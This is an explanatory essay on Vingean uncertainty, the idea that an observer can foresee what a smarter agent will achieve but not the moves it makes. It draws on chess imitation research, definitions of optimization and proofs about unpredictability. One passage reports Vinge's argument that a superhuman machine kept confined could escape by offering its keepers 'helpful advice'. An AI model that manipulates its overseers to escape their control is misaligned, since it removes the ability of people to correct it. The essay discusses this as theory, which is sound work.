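# Vingean uncertainty: predicting the actions and the outcomes of smarter agents

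## What the claim says and where it came from

Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone who watches a more capable agent pursue a known goal and grows less sure of the agent's next move but more sure of where things will end. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, where people want to know what they can foresee about machines that may outthink them. An everyday example is a visitor to an unfamiliar city who gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each intersection, but would have bet heavily before the trip that it would end at the airport. Each turn is an action, a single choice on the way to the goal. Being at the airport is an outcome, a class of end states that count as success, whatever steps led there.

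In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, used the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport to show how odd this kind of prediction is. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by starting from their current positions and running a model forward step by step. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, anyone can work out which face it will show after a hundred minutes without picturing a hundred flips. But the same shortcut also gives the answer for minute 37, while the visitor can predict arriving at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. The visitor doesn't even need to know the starting point, since a friend who lived across town would have taken a different route to the same place. The visitor does need to know that the friend wants them to catch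 the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city.

### From a rejected story to a named principle

The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer who ran into the problem while writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story in 1962, as a high-school senior, about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In the plot, experiments on chimpanzees came before the human hero, and when Vinge described the story to his younger sister, she found everything except the chimpanzee dull. So he wrote the chimpanzee story first. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought it and published it in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge planned to write the "important story", about the human hero, after the first had made him famous.

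Vinge never wrote the story about the human. He once tried something of the kind, and Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can still write a chimpanzee raised towards human intelligence, but a human raised above that level has to make decisions in the plot, and the author has to come up with them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, opens with the passage in which Vinge describes the rejection.

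Vinge drew a much larger lesson from the letter: history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he dates his first use of the word "singularity" for that point to a 1982 panel at an AI conference, where he remarked that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He illustrates this by saying that Mark Twain, brought forward by time machine, would understand the twenty-first century within a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. The best-known version is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge wrote there that writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to get the technology right, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years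 away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future.

Taken literally, the wall means that nobody can know anything about what lies behind it. Several writers have disputed this, and Vinge himself did not stick to it. In the same 1993 paper, he argues that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge is confident of the escape, though he doesn't say what the advice would be. Being confident of an outcome without knowing the actions that lead to it was later named Vingean uncertainty.

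Yudkowsky made the combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes explicit in three blog posts on consecutive days in October 2008, the second of which was *Belief in Intelligence*. He agreed with Vinge that we can't predict a smarter agent's actions, but not that this leaves us totally ignorant. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the first post, which describes the unpredictability of intelligence as a special kind of surprise, "not at all like noise or randomness", because it comes with predictable outcomes. The adjective "Vingean" appeared some years later. In 2015, *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, announced "Vingean Reflection", a technical paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving agent can reason reliably about its own future versions. Arbital's entries then named the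 separate parts of the idea.

### Two halves

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The usual argument is that anyone who could predict the moves could play equally well by copying them. The separate entry on Vingean uncertainty makes this a matter of degree and adds a claim about outcomes: as the agent gets smarter, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

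The principle is only about exact prediction. Yampolskiy, who defends a strong version of it, still allows that statistical guesses about a smarter agent can beat chance. A decent club player who cannot predict a grandmaster's exact move may well be able to narrow it down to a few.

Either half of the claim can be true without the other. A tram passenger on the way to the airport can predict the arrival and every bend before it. When two equally strong grandmasters play, a spectator who barely knows chess can predict neither the moves nor the winner. So evidence for one half is not evidence for the other, and a chess engine's long run of victories is no reason to think that its moves are hard to guess.

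The two halves of the claim also rest on different capability gaps, meaning differences in how good two parties are at the task in hand. How hard an agent's actions are to foresee depends on the gap between the agent and the predictor, the person or machine trying to foresee them, while how likely the agent is to succeed depends on the gap between the agent and whatever stands in its way. An agent can be more capable than the predictor but less capable than its opponent. For example, a chess grandmaster playing the engine Stockfish is far better than a beginner watching the game but weaker than Stockfish, so the beginner can't guess the grandmaster's moves but should still expect the grandmaster to lose.

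Whether an agent is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it. Arbital's statement of the principle specifies a predictor working "without machine aid". A reader's comment under the entry points out that a person could in principle predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s, by working through every calculation with pencil and paper. This would take an absurd amount of time, as the commenter grants, but a second computer running a copy of the program could do it at once. Vinge tells a similar story in the Lightspeed interview, about a friend in robotics who accepted all his claims about the singularity except that it would be unintelligible. The friend argued that it would be perfectly intelligible to anyone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, as he intended to do.

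### What "Kasparov is better" predicts

If a novice cannot predict a strong player's moves, what does the novice's belief in the player's strength amount to? *Belief in Intelligence* explores this question by comparing Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky is too weak a chess player to tell the two apart. In any position, he can only look for the best move he can find, so his guess is the same whether Kasparov or Mr. G is about to play. The statement "Kasparov is the better player" therefore seems to make no difference to what he expects to see.

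A predictor's expectations can be described by a probability distribution, which is a list of the possibilities with a probability for each, adding up to 100 percent. The novice's distribution over the next move is the same for both players, but the distribution over the result favors Kasparov. With invented figures, it might give 65 percent to a win for Kasparov, 25 percent to a draw and 10 percent to a win for Mr. G, while a game between equals would get 30, 40 and 30. The more probability the novice gives to a Kasparov win, the better a player the novice believes Kasparov to be.

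This is a real prediction, because it could turn out to be false, but it is very coarse. "Kasparov wins" covers an immense number of final positions, and the novice has no idea which of them will occur, how many moves the game will last or which pieces will survive. How confident a predictor can be about an outcome always depends on how precisely they describe it.

A novice can be unsure of the moves and still be well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely occur, and so on for other probabilities. Arbital gives a trivial example: if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you assign 5 percent to each, you are guaranteed to be calibrated because exactly one of your 20 predictions will come true. This takes no knowledge of chess. Calibration means being honest about how much one knows, and a novice can do this for both the moves and the result by spreading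 probability almost evenly over the moves while concentrating it on one result.

The novice is equally unable to predict Kasparov's moves and Mr. G's, so the example illustrates the principle that a weak predictor cannot foresee a strong player's exact moves, but not the trend that the stronger the player, the less foreseeable the moves. Unpredictability may keep growing with strength, or it may level off once the player is much stronger than the predictor. The argument from copying doesn't settle this question, which would take records of actual games and predictions to answer.

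### When the claim holds

The domain has to be rich, which means too complicated for the predictor to know the best action in every situation. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an online explainer, says a domain must be rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it. It also counts a domain as rich if its known workings set no firm limit on what an agent could achieve, and gives geopolitics as the example.

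Neither half of the claim holds for tic-tac-toe. If one player opens in the centre, the other must answer in a corner, because a reply on an edge loses against correct play. A person who knows this can predict that any competent opponent will reply in a corner, even an opponent vastly more intelligent than any human. They may not know which corner, but the four are equivalent, so the remaining uncertainty has nothing to do with the opponent's intelligence. Extra intelligence doesn't improve the opponent's prospects either, since two players who both know the game will always draw. Arbital makes the general point that superhuman play cannot exist in a domain simple and closed enough for us to know the best play already.

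An agent can be impossible to predict fully in one domain and fairly easy to predict in another. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

The predictor also has to know the agent's goal. Suppose someone had bribed Kasparov to lose to Mr. G. A novice would see nothing unusual in his moves and would wrongly predict that he would win. The second half of the claim, about outcomes, depends entirely on knowing the goal, while the first half, about actions, hardly depends on it.

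The agent also has to be good enough to overcome the obstacles it meets, and being better than the predictor doesn't guarantee that. The friend may know every street in the city and still miss a flight that leaves in ten minutes. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, a companion to the explainer on the principle, defines the state as one in which you know that the agent will achieve its goal. This is close enough for its example, an ordinary player against Stockfish or the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, but too strong as a general definition. Arbital's "more confident" is safer, and how much more confident depends on how far the agent's ability exceeds what its task requires.

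### Noise, unknown goals and thermostats

A passenger may be unable to predict a driver's turns for several other reasons. A driver who tossed a coin at every intersection would be as hard to predict, turn by turn, as the friend, but nobody would expect that driver to reach the airport. This noise makes the outcome as uncertain as the actions. A passenger who got into a stranger's car by mistake couldn't predict the turns or the destination either, even if the stranger was driving skilfully towards a definite place, because the passenger wouldn't know what that place was.

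The harder cases are those where the outcome is predictable, the steps are not, and no intelligence is involved. One commenter on the 2008 essay brought up pinball. Nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows that it will end up in the hole, and gravity isn't intelligent. Other readers pointed out that if a barrier covers the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a friend who finds a road closed takes another road to the same place.

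Another commenter objected that this was unremarkable because every thermostat behaves this way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection is largely right about the outcome, since a thermostat, unlike a pinball, corrects for disturbances. When a system keeps adjusting its actions to reach a result, the result is easier to predict than the actions, even if the system isn't intelligent.

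But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict because the weather is, and anyone with a good forecast and a guest list could predict them much better. The drive to the airport has the same problem as an example. The visitor lacked information about the city, and with a map and a traffic report could foresee most of the turns without becoming any better at planning. In chess, the novice already has all the information, because every piece is visible, and still cannot tell what Kasparov will do. Chess is therefore a much better test than the drive of whether greater capability by itself makes an agent's actions harder to predict.

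## How uncertain moves can lead to a certain outcome

A novice can be unsure of every move Kasparov will make and still expect him to win. These two beliefs may seem inconsistent, because a chess game consists only of its moves, so someone unsure of every move should also be unsure of the result. In 2008 Yudkowsky answered this objection with a thought experiment about a machine that is exactly as hard to predict as Kasparov but very easy to beat.

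### The random imitator

A weak player, the predictor, estimates the probability that Kasparov would play each legal move in every position that might come up. An engineer then builds a random imitator, a machine that looks up the predictor's probabilities for the current position and uses them to pick a move at random, so that a move given 10 percent is played one time in ten. Yudkowsky called his "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov" because it used his own guesses about Kasparov. Arbital describes a similar machine, RandomBlue, which uses someone's guesses about Deep Blue.

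Suppose the predictor plays against the imitator. Before each of the imitator's moves, the predictor assigns the same probabilities to the possible moves as they would if Kasparov were playing. Yet they expect to lose to Kasparov and to beat the imitator.

The imitator is even weaker than the predictor whose guesses it uses. The predictor always plays the best move they can find, but the imitator plays that move only as often as the predictor thought Kasparov would, which may be one time in three. It occasionally plays a move that looked terrible to the predictor, who gave it a one or two percent chance only because grandmasters sometimes have reasons that a weak player can't see.

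### Forty chances to go wrong

The imitator's small risk of error in each position compounds over a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game contains 40 positions in which the player to move has 20 options that look equally good to the predictor. Nineteen are sound and one loses, for a reason too deep for the predictor to find. The predictor gives each option, including the losing one, a probability of 5 percent. The imitator therefore has a 95 percent chance of avoiding the losing move in one position, but only a 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, chance of avoiding it in all 40. Against an opponent who can punish the mistake, it loses about seven games in eight. The expert can tell the losing move from the other nineteen and avoids it every time.

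Five percent is a plausible figure for a weak player. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) tested chess programs that had learned by copying human games without knowing the rules. On a very crude reading of the results, a standard imitator blundered into a forced checkmate on about 4 percent of its endgame moves, compared with 12 percent for random play. A good predictor would assign much less probability to losing moves, but even at 1 percent per position, the imitator would have only a 67 percent chance of getting through all forty.

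The predictor in this example is perfectly calibrated. They make 800 forecasts of 5 percent over the 40 positions, and the expert plays 40 moves, so exactly 5 percent of the forecasts come true. None of the 40 forecasts about losing moves come true, but picking those out takes chess skill that the predictor lacks.

Information theory can measure how little separates this predictor from someone who can see the traps. The surprisal of an event, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the predictor gave it. An event with a probability of 50 percent has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with 5 percent has 4.32 bits. The entropy of a forecast is the surprisal that the predictor should expect on average, which is the sum of each possibility's surprisal multiplied by its probability. With 20 moves at 5 percent each, the entropy is 4.32 bits. A stronger forecaster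 who could spot the losing move would spread their probability evenly over the other 19 and have an entropy of 4.25 bits.

The difference is 0.07 bits per move, far too small to notice in any one position. Over 40 positions it adds up to just under 3 bits, the surprisal of an event with a probability of 13 percent. The imitator's chance of survival is also 13 percent, because both figures come from multiplying 0.95 by itself 40 times. Two forecasters can therefore be almost equally good at guessing moves even though only one of them understands what decides the game.

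Something similar happened with the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Two neural networks learned to imitate a program that chose its moves by search, meaning that it tried out possible continuations. One network guessed the program's move wrongly 47.0 percent of the time and the other 47.7 percent. The network with the slightly higher error rate was nevertheless about 50 Elo points stronger, apparently because its training took account of how much each mistake would cost. (An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the score to expect when the players meet. A lead of 50 points means about 57 percent.)

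### Imitators that people have built

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program very close to a random imitator. Allie learned from 91 million online games to give probabilities for a human player's next move at any level of skill. One version drew its moves at random from these probabilities, imitating players of the same strength as its opponent. A perfect imitator would score 50 percent against opponents of any strength. This version came close to that against players rated below 2100, but scored only 11.1 percent against players above 2400.

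We would expect this pattern if the imitator falls short because of mistakes that its predictor cannot recognise. Weaker players make many of these mistakes too, so drawing moves at random from the network's predictions imitates them well enough. Strong players avoid blunders that the network still gives some probability. When Allie also searched ahead, for longer in positions where a human would think for longer, it performed at a rating of 2528 against opponents rated 2500, compared with 2136 for the version that only drew moves from its predictions. Its accuracy in predicting human moves, averaged over players of all levels, hardly changed.

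Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had already found the same weakness in Maia, an earlier imitator of human chess players. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 played hundreds of rating points below them. In chess and Go, some versions with added search won more than 90 percent of their games against the imitator without search, and they also predicted human moves better. To find where such improvements come from, Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gave a human-move predictor a chess engine's evaluations of 16 likely moves. Average surprisal fell for elite players. The gain was largest, at 41 percent, in positions where the move the predictor had ranked most likely failed for tactical reasons and the human had avoided it. Those failed moves are real counterparts of the losing moves in the worked example.

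Some of an imitator's weakness comes from drawing its moves at random. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence*, under simplifying assumptions, that a program which draws from the averaged choices of several experts cannot outperform the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Always playing the most likely move instead resembles a majority vote, which cancels out mistakes that only a few of the players would make. Networks that learned only from players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached about 1500 this way, though a network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Allie's rating against 2500-level opponents also rose when it always played the most likely move for a player of that level, but only from 2136 to 2260, so randomness can't have been its main problem there.

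An imitator can still be strong in absolute terms. If Kasparov wrote the list of probabilities, the machine would be formidable, and someone who had solved chess could put 100 percent on a perfect move in every position. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) discusses networks that imitate the search of much stronger engines and play at up to human master strength without searching. Even these networks have a further handicap, because their weaker play takes them into positions that differ from the ones they learned from.

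### Why the moves don't settle the result

Simple arithmetic seems to rule this out. The probability of a whole game is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second move given the first, and so on to the end. White's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that White wins. If the predictor's probabilities for the expert and the imitator agree at every step of every possible game, both players must have the same chance of winning.

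The arithmetic is correct, but no real predictor can carry it out, because there are far too many possible games. It would take logical omniscience, the idealised ability to see at once everything that follows from what one knows. A real predictor instead forms a separate belief about the result, based on Kasparov's record and his desire to win. Arbital calls this the "noncontainment" of belief within the action probabilities, because the predictor's belief about the result is not contained in their beliefs about each move. Strictly speaking, these beliefs are inconsistent. A logically omniscient predictor would have to make them consistent, and could easily do so by no longer assigning 5 percent to moves they could see would lose.

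Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and you don't know which. Your friend has peeked, while a stranger will choose by tossing a coin. You give each of them a 50 percent chance of choosing the left door, but you are sure that your friend will get the prize and give the stranger only a 50 percent chance of getting it. These beliefs are consistent, and more calculation wouldn't change them. The probability of choosing the left door doesn't reflect the fact that only your friend's choice depends on where the prize is.

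In chess, every piece is in view, and the rules determine which moves lose. But a predictor who can't work out which moves lose is in much the same position as one who doesn't know which door the prize is behind. The expert's choice depends on which moves lose, while the imitator's does not. The puzzle therefore arises in chess only if the predictor's reasoning is limited, whereas in the prize example the predictor only has to lack a fact.

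### Good news and bad news from the same surprise

A move that the predictor gave a 5 percent probability has a surprisal of 4.32 bits whether the imitator or Kasparov plays it. But the predictor should react in opposite ways in the two cases.

Suppose that a quiet move would give a player a 60 percent chance of winning, and that the only serious alternative is a queen sacrifice. In the predictor's experience, 19 out of 20 sacrifices that look like this one are blunders that leave a 10 percent chance of winning, and the other one is brilliant and gives a 90 percent chance. To isolate the effect of this move, assume that equally strong players will finish the game no matter who makes it. An expert who can tell the two kinds of sacrifice apart will sacrifice only when it is brilliant, so the predictor expects a sacrifice with probability 5 percent. The imitator therefore also sacrifices 5 percent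 of the time.

If the expert sacrifices, the sacrifice must be brilliant, and the predictor's estimate of the expert's chances rises from about 62 percent to 90 percent. If the imitator sacrifices, the odds are still 19 to 1 that the move is a blunder, and the estimate of the imitator's chances falls from about 58 percent to 14 percent. When the expert makes the quiet move instead, the predictor can conclude that the sacrifice would have failed, but the same quiet move by the imitator is no evidence about the sacrifice.

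According to Arbital, Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays an unexpected move, it must have rated that move above every alternative. The move the predictor favoured may have been worse than it looked, but for an unlikely move to beat all the others, it was probably much better than the predictor thought.

Some readers in 2008 saw a contradiction here. They argued that if Kasparov would never play a dreadful move, the predictor should give that move a probability of zero, and then the imitator would never play it either. But the predictor can't tell the good sacrifices from the bad ones, so the best it can do is give each a probability of 5 percent. Kasparov does sacrifice in 5 percent of such positions, but he chooses which ones.

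A surprising move should raise the predictor's estimate of the expert's chances only if the expert is reliable enough. If a player would choose a bad sacrifice by mistake one time in 100, then about 84 percent of the sacrifices the predictor sees are still brilliant, and seeing one raises the estimate from 61 to 77 percent. If the player would make this mistake one time in 20, only about half of them are brilliant, and the estimate falls from 59 to 51 percent. When a club player's equally fallible opponent gives away a queen, the player shouldn't assume that the opponent has a good reason.

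### Even guesses, pinballs and thermostats

One early objection was that calibration is no achievement if anyone can get it by spreading probability evenly over the legal moves. The standard also seems fragile. If a coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, someone who gives 50 percent to each side is perfectly calibrated, because one of their two 50 percent forecasts always comes true. Someone who gives 49.9 percent to heads and 50.1 percent to tails is wildly miscalibrated, although their forecasts are almost the same.

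Another reader proposed comparing a predictor's average surprisal with the entropy of their forecast, reasoning that people who are more surprised than they expected to be are overconfident. By this test, the 49.9 percent forecast is off by only about 0.003 bits. But this test also has a flaw, because wrong forecasts can pass it. If three outcomes occur 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, a forecast of 45, 45 and 10 percent passes perfectly.

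Calibration is a weak requirement because a predictor can meet it without identifying which moves lose. The thought experiment relies on this weakness, but it doesn't require the predictor to give every move the same probability. Two people can both be calibrated on a quiz if one is 90 percent sure of each answer and gets nine out of ten right, while the other is 80 percent sure and gets eight, even though the first knows more. In chess, a predictor that is better at distinguishing good moves from bad ones produces a stronger imitator, but the imitator will still play worse than the expert as long as the predictor can't distinguish some losing moves from sound ones. Allie's probabilities were far from even, and its random version still lost badly to strong players.

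Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* brought up a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends in the hole. One reader simplified the machine to a set of tubes with junctions where the ball may fall left or right. If dice decide each turn with the same odds as the real machine, the imitation ball also ends up at the bottom, so the odds at each junction are enough to predict the outcome. The odds of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because one also has to know that he is trying to. Another reader remarked that water under gravity never climbs a small rise to reach a longer drop beyond it, but a chess player makes that kind of detour when giving up a queen to win the game.

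The thermostat, which Richard Kennaway raised in the same discussion, is harder to dismiss. He told Yudkowsky to learn control theory, the study of systems that steer a quantity towards a set value. Kennaway saw nothing strange in knowing the result without knowing the actions, because "the actions were chosen to produce the result". He also rejected the contrast with astronomy, saying that astronomers usually compute an orbit from a formula and then correct it for the pull of other bodies, rather than step the planets forward through time. His everyday example was a meeting of blog readers. He predicted from their announcements that most of those who had promised to come had done so, without imagining anyone's journey.

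Imitating a thermostat at random fails as badly as imitating Kasparov at random. Suppose the heating runs 30 percent of the time over a winter, and a predictor who can't see the weather gives it a 30 percent chance of being on at any minute. A heater that switched on at random with that probability would overheat the house on mild days and leave it freezing on cold ones. The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C because its switching depends on the temperature, just as your friend's choice of door depends on where the prize is. Kennaway is therefore right that the whole pattern can occur without intelligence.

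A thermostat differs from Kasparov in why its actions are hard to predict. Someone with a thermometer could predict every click of the thermostat's switch, whereas a chess novice watching Kasparov has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them. A pocket calculator, which few people would call intelligent, can be unpredictable in the same way as Kasparov. When it multiplies two ten-digit numbers, most people can't work out the digits in the time available, though they have all the facts and would be very confident that the answer will be right. The case for calling Kasparov intelligent rests on the variety of positions and opponents he can handle, and more generally on how many kinds of obstacle a person can overcome on the way to a goal.

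### Two definitions

According to *Defining optimization*, a page about research on the theory of agents, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, which is roughly one that steers towards particular results. One proposed definition starts from the observer and another from the system itself.

Abram Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) uses trust in a better planner to define what it means to see someone as an agent. Suppose that Alice is watching Bob and has some goal in mind, which need not be her own. If, on learning that Bob had chosen option *c*, she would also choose *c* for the sake of that goal, whichever option *c* is, then she "endorses" Bob's choices with respect to the goal. In Demski's sense, she sees him as an agent pursuing it. In symbols, C(P | Bob chooses *c*) = *c* for every *c*, where P is Alice's beliefs and C is the way she picks an action from her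 beliefs and the goal.

If Alice learns that the expert would sacrifice the queen, she should do the same, because the sacrifice then has a 90 percent chance of winning, compared with 60 percent for the quiet move. If she learns instead that the imitator drew the sacrifice, she should still prefer the quiet move, because the sacrifice has only a 14 percent chance of winning. The definition therefore distinguishes the expert from the imitator even though Alice assigns their moves identical probabilities. Under the same definition, a thermostat is an agent to anyone who wants the room at 20°C and has no thermometer.

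Demski hoped to compare agents by whose choices Alice would follow if she knew both. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after learning Carol's. A commenter showed that such comparisons need not form a ranking. In the commenter's example, three advisers guess the result of a hidden coin toss. Yves is wrong a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred, while Xavier says "heads" exactly when Zoe is wrong and "tails" otherwise. Alice should follow Yves over Xavier and Zoe over Yves. But if she hears both Zoe and Xavier, she should go against Zoe's guess whenever Xavier says "heads", because Zoe is then wrong.

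A more basic objection is that Alice can only recognise agents at least as good as she is. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't adopt his moves, so she no longer recognises him as an agent. One reader pointed out that children are plainly agents, although adults do almost everything more competently. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals, and that an observer can also choose to judge them from a more limited point of view, with less information or time to think. The second reply seems workable, but it makes agency depend heavily on the point of view chosen.

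Demski had accepted that dependence in an earlier post, *Vingean Agency*, where he describes a kind of agency that disappears when the observer understands too much. Once Bob understands the world better than Alice does, he can predict her by calculation and no longer needs to think about her goals. Commenters objected that the same is true of every useful abstraction. Someone who could track every molecule around a helium balloon would not need the concept of density, and nobody considers that a problem for density. The objection removes some of the mystery, but people who cannot do the calculation still need to consider an agent's goals to predict it.

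Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to an observer. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Builders working on a house will likewise put back a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

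A ball rolling into a valley counts, but only as a weak case, so Flint treats examples like the pinball as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with barriers that would stop the ball on its own. The robot also adds what Flint calls retargetability. A tiny change to its memory could make it push the ball to the top of the hill instead, whereas no comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different place by itself. A thermostat is also easy to retarget, by turning the dial, but it can't do much about a broken window.

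Flint's definition explains why an outcome can be predictable, but it doesn't address whether the steps are. Anyone can predict every guess in the square-root program by running it on a second computer. Demski places Flint's approach at the opposite end of a spectrum from his own, since it suits an observer who knows the whole system and can calculate its path. *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a similar range of methods, from simulating a target in detail to considering only its goal, as an amateur does when predicting the result of a game against Stockfish. The same person can use either method. Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, but he usually just assumes that they will find it.

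## What has been proved about predicting a more capable agent

An amateur can't simulate Stockfish in their head, so they predict it from its goal. Several people have tried to prove that a weaker predictor can never foresee everything a stronger agent will do. The simplest attempt is the copying argument, which appears on Arbital. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well. Someone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore can't predict all its moves unaided.

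### The copying argument as a proof

Yampolskiy turned the copying argument into a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition no person is that smart, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

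The proof assumes that the person predicts every decision correctly, so the contradiction shows only that they must get some wrong. This rules out little, as a chess example with invented figures shows. Suppose an engine always plays the same move in the same position and scores 99 points in 100 games against some grandmaster, while the person could score at most 5. If the person plays whatever move they expect from the engine, each game matches the engine's until their first wrong prediction. They still can't score more than 5, so at least 94 of the 100 games must contain a wrong prediction. One per game is enough, so if each game lasts 40 moves, the person could get only 94 of 4,000 moves wrong and predict more than 97 percent correctly without any contradiction. They could also rule out many moves with complete confidence, such as those that give away the queen for nothing.

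The next step, from predicting the decisions to making them, requires the predictions to arrive in time. Someone who needs a year to work out each of the engine's moves can predict them but can't use the predictions in a game with a clock.

Perfect prediction would make the predictor as strong as the agent, but a predictor can be just as strong and still predict badly. Suppose a chess position offers two ways to force checkmate in three moves, and the engine picks whichever its program lists first. A person might play the position perfectly and still never guess which one the engine will pick. So a failure to predict an agent is not by itself evidence that the agent is smarter.

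The last step, from making the same decisions to being as smart, depends on what counts as part of the predictor. Someone with a second copy of Stockfish on a laptop can foresee the first copy's moves if both run in exactly the same way. They can also play at Stockfish's strength by copying the laptop's moves, but few people would say that they had become as good at chess as Stockfish. If the laptop is part of the predictor, the predictor is no less capable than the agent, but if it isn't, a less capable person has predicted a more capable agent using a tool. The reader who suggested running Deep Blue by hand made a similar point about time. He argued that if being better at chess means more than being faster, a patient person with a pencil is as good as Deep Blue, and if it only means being faster, Vinge's principle needs a time limit.

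A narrower version of the argument does hold. If the agent plays better than the predictor could within a given limit on time and computing, then the predictor will get some of the agent's actions wrong within that limit, including some that affect the result. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't establish how often the predictor will be wrong. Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. His proof doesn't support this, because it only distinguishes a predictor who is always right from one who is sometimes wrong.

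### Results from computer science

Some results in computer science look stronger. The best known is that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that builds on this result. The argument uses a hypothetical AI that runs any program it receives and starts hurting people if the program stops. A method that could tell, for every AI and every input, whether the AI is safe would have to solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

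This rules out a method that works for every AI, but not one that works for a particular AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people build reliable calculators, although the same reasoning shows that no general method can tell whether a program will behave like a calculator. But they don't think this example resolves the question for AI, because a highly intelligent system can probably run any program. They hold that its developers therefore have to show that its behaviour doesn't depend on a computation nobody can foresee.

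The essay then gives an argument meant to cover particular systems too. No intelligent system can be certain what it will conclude before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple method could predict the system's conclusions, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and know them in advance, so no such method exists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, though this would take far more calculation than the choice itself.

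That concession weakens the argument considerably. The argument only works if the method of prediction has to be simpler than the system, but a developer might be willing to use a month of computing to check a decision that takes the system a second. The argument is also weaker for coarse predictions. For example, someone who hasn't decided between pasta and ratatouille can still be practically certain that they will choose something edible.

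### The agent who wants to be unpredictable

In the 1960s, philosophers debated an agent who was no smarter than the predictor but determined to prove the predictor wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined someone choosing among several options who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option they get. This person knows everything the predictor knows about them and has time to work out what follows from it. If the predictor's information correctly implied that they would choose option A, they would work this out and choose something else. So the information can't correctly imply that they will choose A, or any other option.

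Scriven noted that a computer could easily be programmed to behave like this. He concluded that it might be impossible to predict a system's choice even if physical laws fixed everything the system did, although people could explain the choice exactly afterwards.

One objection was that such a person is easy to predict because they will always do the opposite of what the predictor expects. But with more than two options, there is no single opposite. If the person has a hundred options, an observer can be fairly sure they won't pick number 100, but that still leaves 99 others. Scriven remarked that confidence rises as the information in a prediction falls. This is also part of why an observer can be confident in "White wins", though a chess engine's aim and strength add a great deal to that confidence.

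In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, argued that the proof relies on an unstated premise that both the person and the predictor can finish their calculations. Suppose the person thinks for ten minutes before choosing. The predictor works at the same speed and has to reproduce all of that thinking, so it needs more than ten minutes. But the person is trying to reproduce the predictor's calculation, so they now need longer still, and so does the predictor. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that any pair of time limits would let both finish. They compared the problem to an arms race, where there may be no levels of weaponry that satisfy two rival countries at once.

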